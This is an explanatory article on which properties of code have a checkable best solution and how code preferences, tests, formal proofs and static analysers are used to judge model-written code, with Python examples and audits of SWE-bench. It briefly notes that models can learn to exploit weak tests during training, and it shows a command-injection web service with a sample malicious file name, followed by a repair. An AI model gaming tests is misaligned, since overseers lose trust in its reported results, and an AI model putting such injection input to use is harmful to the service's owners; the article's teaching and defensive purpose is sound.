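# Which properties of code have a checkable best solution, and how code preferences are used in training

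## What it means for code to have a checkable best solution

A code model is a large language model that writes computer programs from a description in ordinary language. Some are general models, such as GPT and Claude. Others, such as StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, were trained mainly on source code. Researchers evaluate a code model by giving it programming tasks and running unit tests on the programs it writes. A unit test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the required output.

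*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval for this purpose. It contains 164 handwritten Python problems, with an average of 7.7 tests each. Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. Earlier work had mostly compared the text of a model's program with that of a reference solution. Chen and colleagues argued against that method because many different programs do the same job, and in their samples wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did.

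A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a score has to state how many attempts it allows. The usual score is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. The evaluator draws n programs per problem, where n is at least k, counts the number c that pass, and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

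The fraction is the share of all possible draws of k programs from the n that contain no passing program. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a worked case in which 50 of 200 programs pass. Pass@1 is then 0.25, and the formula puts pass@10 at about 0.95. (The guide prints 0.94, which is what the simpler expression 1 − (1 − 0.25)^10 yields. Chen and colleagues advise against that shortcut because it is biased.)

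Tests alone are becoming less useful for telling the strongest models apart. Success rates on HumanEval had passed 95% by 2025, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, reports a top score of 97.00% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects. When nearly every answer passes, judging which code is better requires other criteria.

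### Six properties and how tools measure them

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) studies six properties of code side by side, and the published version, *Aligning with Human Coding Preferences for Improving Code Generation* (Yin, Ni and Yang, 2026), keeps the same six. Correctness means that the program produces the required outputs, and tests measure it. Security means freedom from vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker could exploit. A code smell is a pattern in working code that suggests a deeper design or maintenance problem. Security and smells are commonly checked with a static analyser, a tool that inspects code without running it and reports suspected faults. Yin and colleagues used warnings from Pylint, a static analyser for Python, to find smells.

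The other three properties, efficiency, complexity and conciseness, are amounts. Efficiency is how much time and computing resources a program uses. Yin and colleagues measured it by counting the instructions the processor executes, because clock time also depends on what else the machine is doing. They measured complexity as cyclomatic complexity, the number of linearly independent paths through a routine. A routine without branches scores 1, and each loop or `if` adds 1. They measured conciseness as length in tokens, the small units that software splits text into.

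Most of these numbers are proxy metrics, which a tool computes in place of the quality people care about. For example, a token count stands in for ease of reading. Kadam describes every measure except correctness as a proxy and says that researchers have questioned whether these proxies are valid.

A code preference is a judgement that one of two programs for the same task is better, either overall or on a named property. Researchers store these judgements as preference pairs, each with a task, a chosen program and a rejected one. A pair does not record how much better a third program might have been.

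### Four ways to find a duplicate

Suppose the task is to report whether any value in a list occurs more than once. Here are four Python functions for it.

```python
def check_pairs(items):
    for i in range(len(items)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(items)):
            if items[i] == items[j]:
                return True
    return False

def check_sorted(items):
    ordered = sorted(items)
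    for i in range(1, len(ordered)):
        if ordered[i - 1] == ordered[i]:
            return True
    return False

def check_seen(items):
    seen = set()
    for item in items:
        if item in seen:
            return True
        seen.add(item)
    return False

def check_set(items):
    return len(items) != len(set(items))
```

`check_pairs` compares each element with every later one, or 499,500 comparisons for a list of 1,000 different values. `check_sorted` sorts the list so that equal values are adjacent, then compares each element only with the next. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Testing if a number occurs more than once* proposed this method after estimating that a slower function would take 30 minutes on one of the test lists.

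`check_seen` uses a set, which can look up a value quickly, and stops at the first repeat. TheServerSide's *Finding duplicate entries in a list in Python* has a very similar version. `check_set`, which follows note.nkmk.me's *Check If a List Has Duplicates in Python*, builds a set from the list. Because a set keeps only one copy of each value, the list contains a duplicate if the set is smaller.

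### Three questions behind the word "verifiable"

People who call a property of code verifiable may be answering any of three questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

A tool can test whether a program meets a standard, but only once someone has decided which inputs the task includes. All four functions pass on a few dozen lists of whole numbers. On a list that contains other lists, `check_seen` and `check_set` stop with an error because, as note.nkmk.me explains, a Python set cannot hold lists. On a list that mixes numbers with text, `check_sorted` fails because Python has no order between the two. Only `check_pairs`, the slowest of the four on long lists without repeats, handles both cases. Whether the other three are correct therefore depends on whether the task includes such lists.

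A tool can rank programs by cyclomatic complexity without anyone choosing a threshold. The four functions score 4, 3, 3 and 1. Speed also gives an order, but that order depends on the input. In timings posted under the heading *fastest way to check if duplicates exist in a python list*, the one-line set comparison took 3.09 milliseconds on one ordinary Python list, while two early-exit functions took 8.07 and 9.34. If the first two elements of a very long list are duplicates, the order reverses, because `check_seen` stops after two elements while `check_set` still reads the whole list.

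A property of code has a checkable optimum if someone can show that a given program has reached the best possible value. Ranking programs by speed doesn't show this, because a faster one may be missing from the comparison. The same set of timings included another method, built on the numerical library NumPy, that took 1.83 milliseconds. A reader who had timed only the four functions above would have wrongly picked the one that took 3.09 milliseconds as the fastest, and could not have detected the mistake from that figure.

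Theory can sometimes set a lower limit on the work a task requires. A contributor to the Swift forum thread *Checking if an array contains duplicate elements* pointed out that if all the elements differ, any method has to look at every one to be sure. The work must therefore grow at least in proportion to the length of the list. The set-based functions achieve that rate on average, so no method can improve on their rate of growth. (If a method may only compare elements with each other, the lower limit rises to the order of n log n steps, and sorting meets it.) But the tools measure how many instructions a program executes, and these limits on growth don't determine the fewest instructions possible for a given list.

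General accounts of verifiability tend not to address whether the best solution can be recognised. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on which tasks AI can be trained to master, Wei names five conditions. They include agreement on what good solutions are and, separately, ease of ranking solutions, but not the ability to recognise the best one. Wei's example is the search for the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. It meets all five conditions, since a program can check any packing and compare any two, but finding a smaller hexagon is not evidence that it is the smallest possible.

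### Two published classifications

Yin and colleagues sort six properties of code by whether a best solution can be recognised. They put correctness, security and code smells in a class "with objectively verifiable optimal solutions", and efficiency, complexity and conciseness in a class without them. For efficiency, their reason is that a faster program may exist that nobody has discovered, or that would take too many resources to find.

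*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) divides the properties of code differently. It introduces CodePrefBench, a benchmark in which a person or a model picks the better of two programs. The benchmark treats correctness, efficiency and security as verifiable and separates them from developers' general preferences. It has no separate categories for code smells, complexity or conciseness.

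The two teams therefore disagree about efficiency because they needed to measure it for different purposes, even though both count processor instructions. A benchmark of pairs needs a reliable label for which program is more efficient, and instruction counts supply that. Liu and colleagues also kept only clear-cut pairs and threw out ties, which removed most of the doubtful rankings.

To select a training method, Yin and colleagues needed to know whether the chosen program in a pair is already as good as a program can get. They reasoned that if it is, teaching a model to imitate it should be enough, but otherwise training should leave room to improve on it. In the duplicate task, an instruction count could correctly label `check_set` better than `check_pairs` on a long list of distinct numbers, but training that only copies `check_set` would not reach the NumPy version.

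The two classifications are therefore compatible, but this is easy to miss because "verifiable" has two senses. Programs can be ranked by efficiency, but for most tasks there is no way to check that a program is as efficient as possible. Both classifications treat security as verifiable, for different reasons. CodePrefBench does so because an analyser can tell a vulnerable program from its repaired version, and Yin and colleagues do so because a program with no vulnerabilities left can't be made more secure.

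### Zero defects and open-ended quantities

The tools that check correctness, security and code smells all count faults, and a count of faults cannot fall below zero. A program with no failed tests or no warnings has reached that limit, and a reader can tell this without knowing any other program for the task. The limit of these zero-defect standards comes from how the tools count faults, so it is the same for every task. Yin and colleagues accordingly treat the labels as binary, 1 for the chosen program and 0 for the rejected one, and do not compute a gap between them.

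Instructions, paths and tokens are quantities to minimise. Zero is a lower limit for instructions too, but no program that performs the task can reach it. The relevant limit is the lowest value that any correct program for the task can have, which is usually unknown.

| Property | What the tool computes | Does the program meet a standard? | Which of two programs is better? | Is nothing better possible? |
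|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Failed tests | Yes, for the tests at hand | Only while at least one program fails | Yes: no failures |
| Security | Analyser warnings or successful attacks | Yes, for the rules or attacks tried | Only while at least one has a fault | Yes: no faults reported |
| Code smells | Analyser warnings | Yes, for the rules switched on | Only while at least one has a warning | Yes: no warnings |
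| Efficiency | Processor instructions | Only against a limit someone picks | Yes, for given inputs | Rarely; theory may limit the rate of growth |
| Complexity | Independent paths | Only against a limit someone picks | Yes, with frequent ties | Only when the count is 1, or by a proof for the task |
| Conciseness | Tokens | Only against a limit someone picks | Yes | Rarely; someone must rule out every shorter program |

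Programs are easiest to rank on properties whose best value is hardest to recognise. An analyser can confirm that a program has reached the best value, zero warnings, but it can't rank two programs that both have none. If two programs have different instruction counts, the one with the lower count ranks higher, though the counts don't show whether an even faster program exists.

All of this assumes the program is correct. A duplicate checker whose only line is `return False` has no vulnerabilities and a complexity of 1, and it is shorter and faster than any of the four functions above. Kadam notes that a program that does nothing is trivially secure, and treats correctness as a condition to hold fixed while other properties improve. Similarly, for properties other than correctness, Yin and colleagues discarded every solution from their data that failed a test.

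Anyone can turn an open-ended quantity into a pass-or-fail standard by picking a limit. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) lists quality measures, including running time and cyclomatic complexity, that can each serve as a score or as a condition in a filter. Yin and colleagues used the solution supplied with each task as the limit when they evaluated their models. They adapted pass@k so that c counts only the programs that pass all tests and also beat that solution, for example by being shorter. Meeting this standard shows only that a program is better than one particular solution. On a long list without duplicates, `check_sorted`, `check_set` and the NumPy version would all pass if the limit were the running time of `check_pairs`.

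Fault counts can also rank solutions that fall short of the limit. Yin and colleagues chose their correctness pairs by scoring each solution on the tests it passed, with more credit for tests that few solutions pass.

The boundary between the two groups does not hold in every case. `check_set` has a cyclomatic complexity of 1, the lowest possible value, so its complexity is verifiably minimal for this task, although Yin and colleagues list complexity among the properties without a verifiable optimum. Minimum length is harder to verify. `check_set` looks as short as a named function could be, but rewriting it as a lambda, Python's shorthand for a small function, and assigning that to a name saves a couple of tokens. Pylint warns against doing this, so the shorter program is no longer free of smells.

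Whether code meets a zero-defect standard also depends on the tool used to check it. None of the four functions uses a file, a database or a network, so a security analyser would have little to examine, and a clean report would mean little. Yin and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale. Their tasks were mostly algorithmic puzzles, which rarely contain vulnerabilities, so they had to insert some to have something to compare. With its default settings, Pylint warns about all four functions because none has a docstring, a description placed under the function's name. It also suggests a different loop for `check_pairs`. With the docstring rules switched off, the other three functions get no warnings, even though their code hasn't changed.

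## Correctness: tests, specifications and proofs

Zero failed tests is the best possible count, but a wrong program can also achieve it if the tests are weak. The fifth duplicate checker, below, compares each element only with the next one, as `check_sorted` does, but without sorting first.

```python
def check_adjacent(items):
    for i in range(1, len(items)):
        if items[i - 1] == items[i]:
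            return True
    return False

assert check_adjacent([]) == False
assert check_adjacent([1, 2, 3]) == False
assert check_adjacent([4, 4]) == True
assert check_adjacent([1, 2, 2, 3]) == True
```

The function passes all four tests, which together execute every line, but it is still wrong. For `[1, 2, 1]` it returns `False` because the two equal values aren't next to each other.

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) audited 33 studies that bear on how researchers judge bug fixes in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*. They call a fix plausible if it passes a given test suite. A correct fix must have the right behaviour on every input that belongs to the task. One failed test shows that a program is wrong, provided the test itself is right, but passing every test doesn't show that the program works on untested inputs.

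### What Rice's theorem rules out

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is correct. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program does when it runs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Undecidable means that no algorithm gives the right yes-or-no answer for every program.

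The proof is short enough to give for the duplicate task. Suppose a tool could decide, for every program, whether it is a correct duplicate checker. Take any other program `a` and any input `x`, and write this function:

```python
def t(items):
    a(x)                        # run the other program first
    return check_pairs(items)   # then answer correctly
```

If `a` halts on `x`, then `t` is a correct duplicate checker. If `a` runs forever, `t` never returns an answer, so it is incorrect. By determining whether `t` is correct, the tool would therefore also determine whether `a` halts on `x`. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm solves for all programs and inputs.

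The theorem is about a single procedure that handles all programs, so it doesn't prevent anyone from proving that `check_pairs` is correct. It also permits tools that sometimes give no answer, and tools that reject some correct programs because they accept only those whose authors supply enough extra information for a proof. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the text itself, so a tool can always count a program's tokens or the paths through its code.

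### Example tests, generated tests and properties

In most tests, as in the four above, a person chose the input and wrote down the expected output. Besides the choice of inputs, such tests depend on the expected outputs being right and on the software that runs the tests reporting the results accurately. The second assumption can fail. Wu and colleagues describe an audit, UTBoost, that repaired the program that reads the test logs of SWE-bench Verified. That repair alone changed the outcome for 79 submitted fixes. In an older set of repairs to the PHP interpreter, the repaired interpreter was part of the software that judged its own tests.

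A program can also generate the inputs, as EvalPlus (2023) did for HumanEval. A language model wrote new inputs and a program mutated them to make more. Preconditions filtered out invalid inputs, and a reference solution supplied the expected outputs. The larger suites exposed failures that HumanEval's original tests had missed. The same method, with `check_pairs` as the reference, would quickly expose the error in `check_adjacent`, since a few hundred random lists would include a case like `[1, 2, 1]`.

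Generated tests add the assumptions that the reference solution is correct and that the generator produces only inputs within the task. One study that Wu and colleagues cover ran generated tests on 257 Java patches (sets of changes to existing code) that earlier researchers had labelled correct. The tests flagged 16 of the patches as incorrect. On inspection, ten were wrong and six were false alarms.

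A fuzzer needs no reference solution. It runs a program on many generated inputs and checks for crashes and similar failures. Even long fuzzing misses some faults. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared a fuzzer with BigSleep, a bug finder based on a language model, on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. In six months the fuzzer found 37 vulnerabilities and BigSleep found 45, with an overlap of 25%. Groß notes that this comparison tends to understate the overlap, and separate experiments put it at roughly 60%. Under either estimate, each method missed many faults that the other could find.

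Software can also fail without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. `check_adjacent` has a logic bug but never crashes on a list of numbers, so a fuzzer could run it indefinitely and report nothing.

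A property-based test can catch such bugs without a reference solution. The tester writes a rule that should hold for every input, and a generator looks for an input that breaks it. Two rules for the duplicate task might be:

- Reordering a list does not change the answer.
- Joining a non-empty list to a copy of itself always gives `True`.

`check_adjacent` breaks the first rule, since it returns `True` for `[1, 1, 2]` and `False` for `[1, 2, 1]`. A function that always returns `False` satisfies the first rule but breaks the second. A function whose only line is `return len(items) > 1` satisfies both rules but wrongly returns `True` for `[1, 2]`. To exclude it, the tester needs another rule, for example that a list of consecutive whole numbers has no duplicates. Someone using property-based tests still has to assume that the rules together fully specify the task and that the generator has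 tried the inputs that would expose a bug.

### Specifications and proofs

A formal specification states in logic which outputs are acceptable for every permitted input. For a list of n elements, the duplicate task has this one:

$$\text{result} = \text{True} \iff \exists\, i, j:\; 0 \le i < j < n \,\text{ and }\, \text{items}[i] = \text{items}[j]$$

In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer can give a function a postcondition, a statement that must be true when the function returns. The verifier turns the code and the postcondition into logical formulas, and a solver tries to prove them. Loops are difficult to verify because they may run any number of times, so the programmer often has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true before every pass.

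For the outer loop of `check_pairs`, a suitable invariant is that no element before position i equals any later element. It holds at the start, when i is 0, because there are no earlier elements. Each pass compares element i with every later element, and if none match, the invariant also holds for i + 1. When the loop ends, the invariant covers the whole list, so `False` is the right answer. If the function returns `True`, it has just found the i and j that the specification requires. This argument covers lists of every length, which no set of tests can do. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because the programmer found the invariant and the tool only had to check it.

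Systems such as Lean and Rocq work with more general proofs, and a small program checks each step. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this suits language models well, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Before language models, the labour of writing proofs was a serious obstacle. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a verified C compiler whose proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler.

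Anyone relying on a checked proof must still trust the checker, the mathematical model of the programming language, and often the compiler that turns the source code into machine code. Some teams avoid having to trust the compiler by proving statements about the machine code directly. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof of this kind for a complete Linux program.

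The remaining assumption is that the specification expresses what the user meant. Suppose someone weakens the duplicate specification by writing "only if" in place of "if and only if", which allows the function to return `False` even when there is a duplicate. A function that always returns `False` meets this specification, and a verifier would correctly accept it. No proof can show that a specification matches the user's intention, because the intention isn't a formal object. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, people had to compare the formal statements with their intended meaning by hand, over dozens of iterations, and a full cryptographic protocol can require reading a thousand lines of Lean. They still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper.

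### How often better tests overturn a pass

SWE-bench gives a system a bug report or feature request and a copy of the project's code, and the system writes a patch. Several audits since 2025 have applied stricter checks to patches that passed the benchmark's tests.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files that changed along with the official fix, so a patch can pass even if it breaks another part of the project. The researchers ran all of the project's tests on passing patches from three systems, then used a tool called PatchDiff to generate tests on which a patch and the official fix behave differently.

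*SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthens the benchmark's tests in two stages. It first adds tests for code that the fix affects but the old tests never run. It then creates wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and adds tests that reject them. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) audited patches by Claude Opus 4.8 by having a second model search for a test that the official fix passes and the patch fails.

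| Audit | Stricter check | Passing patches that failed it |
|---|---|---|
| *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* | All the project's own tests | 68 of 877 (7.8%) |
| *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* | Generated comparison with the official fix | 260 of 877 (29.6%) |
| *SWE-ABS* | Strengthened tests | 2,184 of 11,041 (19.8%) |
| Ma and colleagues | Search for a test that separates patch and official fix | 134 of 425 (31.5%) |

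The counts in the first three rows come from Wu and colleagues. Ma and colleagues report their result as 26.8% of passing patches, but that figure is the percentage-point drop across all 500 tasks, from 85.0% to 58.2%. The drop equals 31.5% of the patches that passed.

The lowest figure is the most reliable, because it is based on tests that the projects' own developers wrote. The others depend to varying degrees on a single official fix, and a patch can behave differently from that fix without being wrong. The PatchDiff researchers examined 77 of their 260 suspicious patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Ma and colleagues did not sort their cases this way, so their 134 may include some acceptable alternatives.

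Stronger tests can also reject good code. Before its main evaluation, *SWE-ABS* inspected its new tests for all 500 tasks, found 53 tasks with tests tied to incidental behaviour of the official fix, and revised or removed them. OpenAI had found similar faults in the original benchmark when at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks. Some tests required a particular implementation, and others checked for things the task description never mentioned. OpenAI had picked tasks on which models performed inconsistently, so the review doesn't show how common these faults are across the whole benchmark.

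Tests are weakest when a model writes them for its own use. In a study reported by Wu and colleagues, a system wrote both patches and tests for 449 tasks. Of the patches that passed the system's own tests, 21.8% failed the benchmark's hidden tests when the model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 33.0% when it was GPT-4o. After the system revised the patches using its own test results, these shares rose to 25.5% and 35.9%. For Claude, revision led to 22 more patches passing the system's own tests, but only 8 more passing both sets of tests. These models are older, but the problem isn't specific to them. If a model misreads the task, its tests and its patch may share the same mistake. Models can also learn to exploit weak tests during training.

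Writing a test suite that separates correct patches from incorrect ones is much harder than reproducing a bug. The SWEPatchTest benchmark measures both abilities on 619 tasks. In 59.29% of tasks, the best system wrote tests that failed on the buggy code and passed on the official fix. In only 9.21% of tasks, its tests also classified every other sampled patch correctly.

### How far verified code generation has come

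Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks this has happened, citing the growing number of verification startups and the developers of leading coding tools who now discuss formal verification. Keles also warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) shows how much easier proofs have become to produce. Working with Theorem, a formal-methods company, Anthropic had its model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project. Each run of a fuzz test passes one input to the library and shows only whether that input causes a crash. As OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации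 существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains, the team automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB makes the program crash. The proofs run to about 180 million lines of Rocq. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

The proofs cover every input up to the size limit, but only for 239 entry points into the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. They apply to code compiled for RISC-V processors in a modelled Linux environment, and they exclude faults from multithreading, dynamic linking and misbehaving hardware. They also don't show in general that the libraries compute the right results, since a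 parser that silently dropped half of a document could meet a specification that requires only a normal exit.

Other parts of the project used fuller specifications. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format conforms to the format's published standard. The team also generated an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal account of how the standard interpreter behaves. The proof could not establish that the two interpreters agree in practice, so the team tested this by running more than 1.7 million random programs through both. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known edge cases.

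A verifier's acceptance rate means little unless we know what the specifications required. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a published method in which a language model writes Dafny code and a compiler translates it into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the model, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the samples for HumanEval, but 94.7% of the accepted samples had no postcondition. For these, the verifier had established that, under certain assumptions, the code was well formed and would terminate, but it had proved no general statement about the code's output.

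Code can also satisfy its postcondition and still be wrong. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only a result of at least zero. For the list `[5, 3, 7]`, the function returns 0 and the verifier accepts it. The team's own system requires every verified component to have a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 11.48% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 14.82% on another.

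Ma and colleagues built formal specifications, implementations and proofs for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One task concerns a plotting library that cut off part of a chart. Its specification requires a box to contain every point of the plot and each side of the box to touch a point. Without the second condition, an enormous box would satisfy the specification. Where the new code calls existing functions, the proofs assume that those functions behave as described, and the team tested these descriptions on generated inputs. Because the verified code is usually in a different language from the project's Python, the team relies on reviewing models to assess whether the two versions match.

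With these specifications, the team could measure separately how well a model writes code and how well it writes specifications. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.0% of the tasks without a specification, judged by the hidden tests. Given the prepared specification, it solved between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the verification system. Part of the gain came from learning which functions to change, but the specification added 6.9 points on average beyond that. When the model had to write its own specification first, it did no better than without one. About 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and those that failed usually left part of the required behaviour unconstrained.

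The system that wrote the prepared specifications could see the official fix and the tests, which no user would have. The experiment therefore measures how much a good specification helps once it exists, and getting one remains the hard part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) reach the same view in *The proof is in the spec*, drawing on their work at a verification company. They conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling.

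*AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) recovers a program's specification from the conversation in which a developer and a model wrote the code. For each of 72 coding sessions at a company, a model wrote a specification in ordinary language, and a second model, which had seen neither the code nor the conversation, rebuilt the program from it. The researchers scored the rebuilt programs from 0 to 6 on tests, behavioural checks and overall agreement with the original. The average was 5.06, and it rose to 5.74 after they refined the specifications. In one example, the program rebuilt from the recovered specification got a perfect score, while the one rebuilt from the developer's own summary of the change got 0.5.

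These scores show that the specifications describe the existing code well. They are weaker evidence about what the developers wanted, because the method treats whatever a developer accepted in the session as a requirement. If the developer overlooked a bug, the recovered specification may require the buggy behavior.

### The optimum is a set of programs

Let D be the set of permitted inputs and S(x) the set of acceptable outputs for an input x. The correct programs are then

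$$C = \{\, p : p \text{ halts on } x \text{ and } p(x) \in S(x), \text{ for every } x \in D \,\}$$

If correctness is the only criterion, every program in the set C is a best solution. For lists of whole numbers, C includes all four of the earlier duplicate checkers. Correct bug fixes also vary. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, in which 45 had different code from the developer's patch, and some changed a different part of the program.

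The set of programs that pass a test suite is larger than C, and it contains all of C as long as the tests accept every output that S allows. Adding a test can remove programs from this set but never add any. An overly strict test also removes members of C, as the 53 faulty tasks in *SWE-ABS* show.

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, and a single wrong output shows that it doesn't. For some programs, nobody may have either a proof or a wrong output. If nobody has written the specification down, even experts disagree about which programs are correct. In one study, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five judgments per patch, and the judgments were unanimous for only 118 patches.

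Correctness therefore has a checkable best solution only relative to a specification. Yin and colleagues used tests, so the chosen programs in their correctness pairs are plausible in the sense above, and some may be wrong. We can't estimate how many from the audits of SWE-bench, because a patch to a large project can fail in more ways than a solution to a short puzzle. But a model trained to imitate those programs will also learn from any mistakes the tests missed.

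## Security and code smells: what a clean report from an analyser shows

Tests and proofs need someone to say what a program should do. A static analyser comes with its own list of suspicious patterns, so it can check code that has neither tests nor a specification. It can find vulnerabilities that no test has triggered, but it can also produce false positives.

### From untrusted input to a dangerous call

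MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), gives each known type a number. CWE-78 is command injection, in which an attacker makes a program run the attacker's own commands. The small web service below has this weakness. It takes a file name and returns the lines that occur more than once in that file.

```python
import subprocess
from flask import Flask, request

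app = Flask(__name__)

@app.route("/duplicates")
def duplicates():
    name = request.args["file"]
    command = "sort " + name + " | uniq -d"
    return subprocess.check_output(command, shell=True)
```

The `sort` command puts equal lines next to each other, and `uniq -d` prints one copy of each repeated line. The service pastes the file name into a line of text and passes that line to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. This works for `numbers.txt`. But a shell treats a semicolon as the end of a command, so a visitor who asks for `numbers.txt; rm numbers.txt` deletes the file.

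An analyser first parses the code into a syntax tree, in which every call, assignment and argument is a separate node. The simplest rules look for a pattern in this tree. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, describe two such tools: Bandit, which runs a set of security checks on the tree of a Python program, and Semgrep, whose rules follow the syntax of the code they match. For example, a rule that flags every call containing `shell=True` would catch the service above, but it would also flag a call whose command is fixed text that no visitor can change.

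CodeQL, a more elaborate analyser, stores the code in a database and follows data from one function to another. This is called taint analysis. It relies on a list of sources, where untrusted data enters a program, and a list of sinks, where such data can do harm. For the service it works like this:

1. `request.args` is a source, so the analyser marks `name` as tainted.
2. `command` contains `name`, so the analyser marks it as well.
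3. `command` goes into a shell call, which is a sink, so the analyser reports the path from source to sink.

The analyser reports nothing if the path goes through a function that makes the data safe, such as Python's `shlex.quote`, which makes the shell read the whole file name as a single piece of text. These lists also cause errors. For example, if a project reads its input through a function that isn't on the list of sources, the analyser never follows the data.

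A better repair avoids the shell altogether:

```python
    ordered = subprocess.check_output(["sort", "--", name])
    return subprocess.check_output(["uniq", "-d"], input=ordered)
```

Now a semicolon is just another character in a file name, and the two dashes stop `sort` from reading the name as an option. A visitor can still name any file the service has permission to read, and see its repeated lines. That is a different weakness, which a rule for command injection isn't designed to detect.

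### How much a clean report changes the odds

A false positive is a warning about code that is safe. A false negative is a vulnerability that the analyser doesn't report. Researchers summarise the two kinds of error as

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct warnings}}{\text{all warnings}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{vulnerable programs flagged}}{\text{all vulnerable programs}}$$

No analyser can avoid both missed faults and false alarms on every program. Rice's theorem applies because whether a visitor's text can reach the shell depends on what the program does when it runs. Checking whether the analyser prints a warning is much easier, since anyone can run it. Zero warnings is therefore a checkable target, but a weaker claim than zero faults, and published error rates show how much weaker.

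In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), two trained reviewers labelled 1,080 programs that GPT-4o had written. They checked each program only for the weakness its task was built around, and found it in 39% of the programs. CodeQL detected about a third of these cases and Semgrep about half.

In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared analyser warnings with real attacks on 28,984 programs that had passed their functional tests. They ran an exploit against each program and also checked it with CodeQL and Joern, another analyser. The exploit and analyser results conflicted for 36.8% of the programs. The faults the analysers missed included off-by-one bounds checks, in which the code has the right kind of check but the wrong limit.

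*Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) gives a more favourable result. It compared CodeQL with manual inspection on 40 programs, and the two agreed on 37.

The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published figures, give the share of programs that were vulnerable, first among all programs and then among those with a clean report.

| Study | Analyser | Precision | Recall | Vulnerable, all programs | Vulnerable, clean report |
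|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firouzi and Ghafari | CodeQL | 0.67 | 0.34 | 39% | about 32% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | Semgrep | 0.52 | 0.54 | 39% | about 30% |
| Yu and colleagues | CodeQL and Joern | 0.87 | 0.60 | about 75% | about 62% |
| *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* | CodeQL | 0.95 | 0.905 | 53% | 10% |

In the two larger studies, a clean report lowered the chance of a vulnerability by only 7 to 13 percentage points. The result in the last row partly reflects the researchers' choice of a sample with equal numbers of flagged and clean programs. With four clean programs for every flagged one, the same error rates would give a recall of about 0.70. The study also used CodeQL queries that earlier researchers had inspected and corrected for that benchmark.

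The exploit is also an imperfect standard, because a program can resist it and still have vulnerabilities it doesn't trigger. That may be true of some of the 27% of resistant programs that the analysers flagged. But the analysers also made mistakes on code whose status was known, missing 17% of the original vulnerable versions and flagging 13% of the official repairs.

Combining analysers can still leave many vulnerabilities undetected, partly because their findings overlap. In Firouzi and Ghafari's figures, Semgrep found most of what CodeQL found, and the two together caught about 58% of the vulnerable programs. Results for the same code can also vary widely between analysers. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025), the share of programs judged secure was 99% with CodeQL, 75% with Bandit and 65% with Bearer. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) found similar discrepancies between CodeQL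 and Snyk Code on C and C++ programs, and traced them to the tools' different sets of queries. It also notes that CodeQL could only analyse files that compiled, so a file without warnings may not have been examined.

Some weaknesses have no pattern for a rule to match. On SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 Python tasks with security tests, Lunghi and colleagues found that the analysers Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure.

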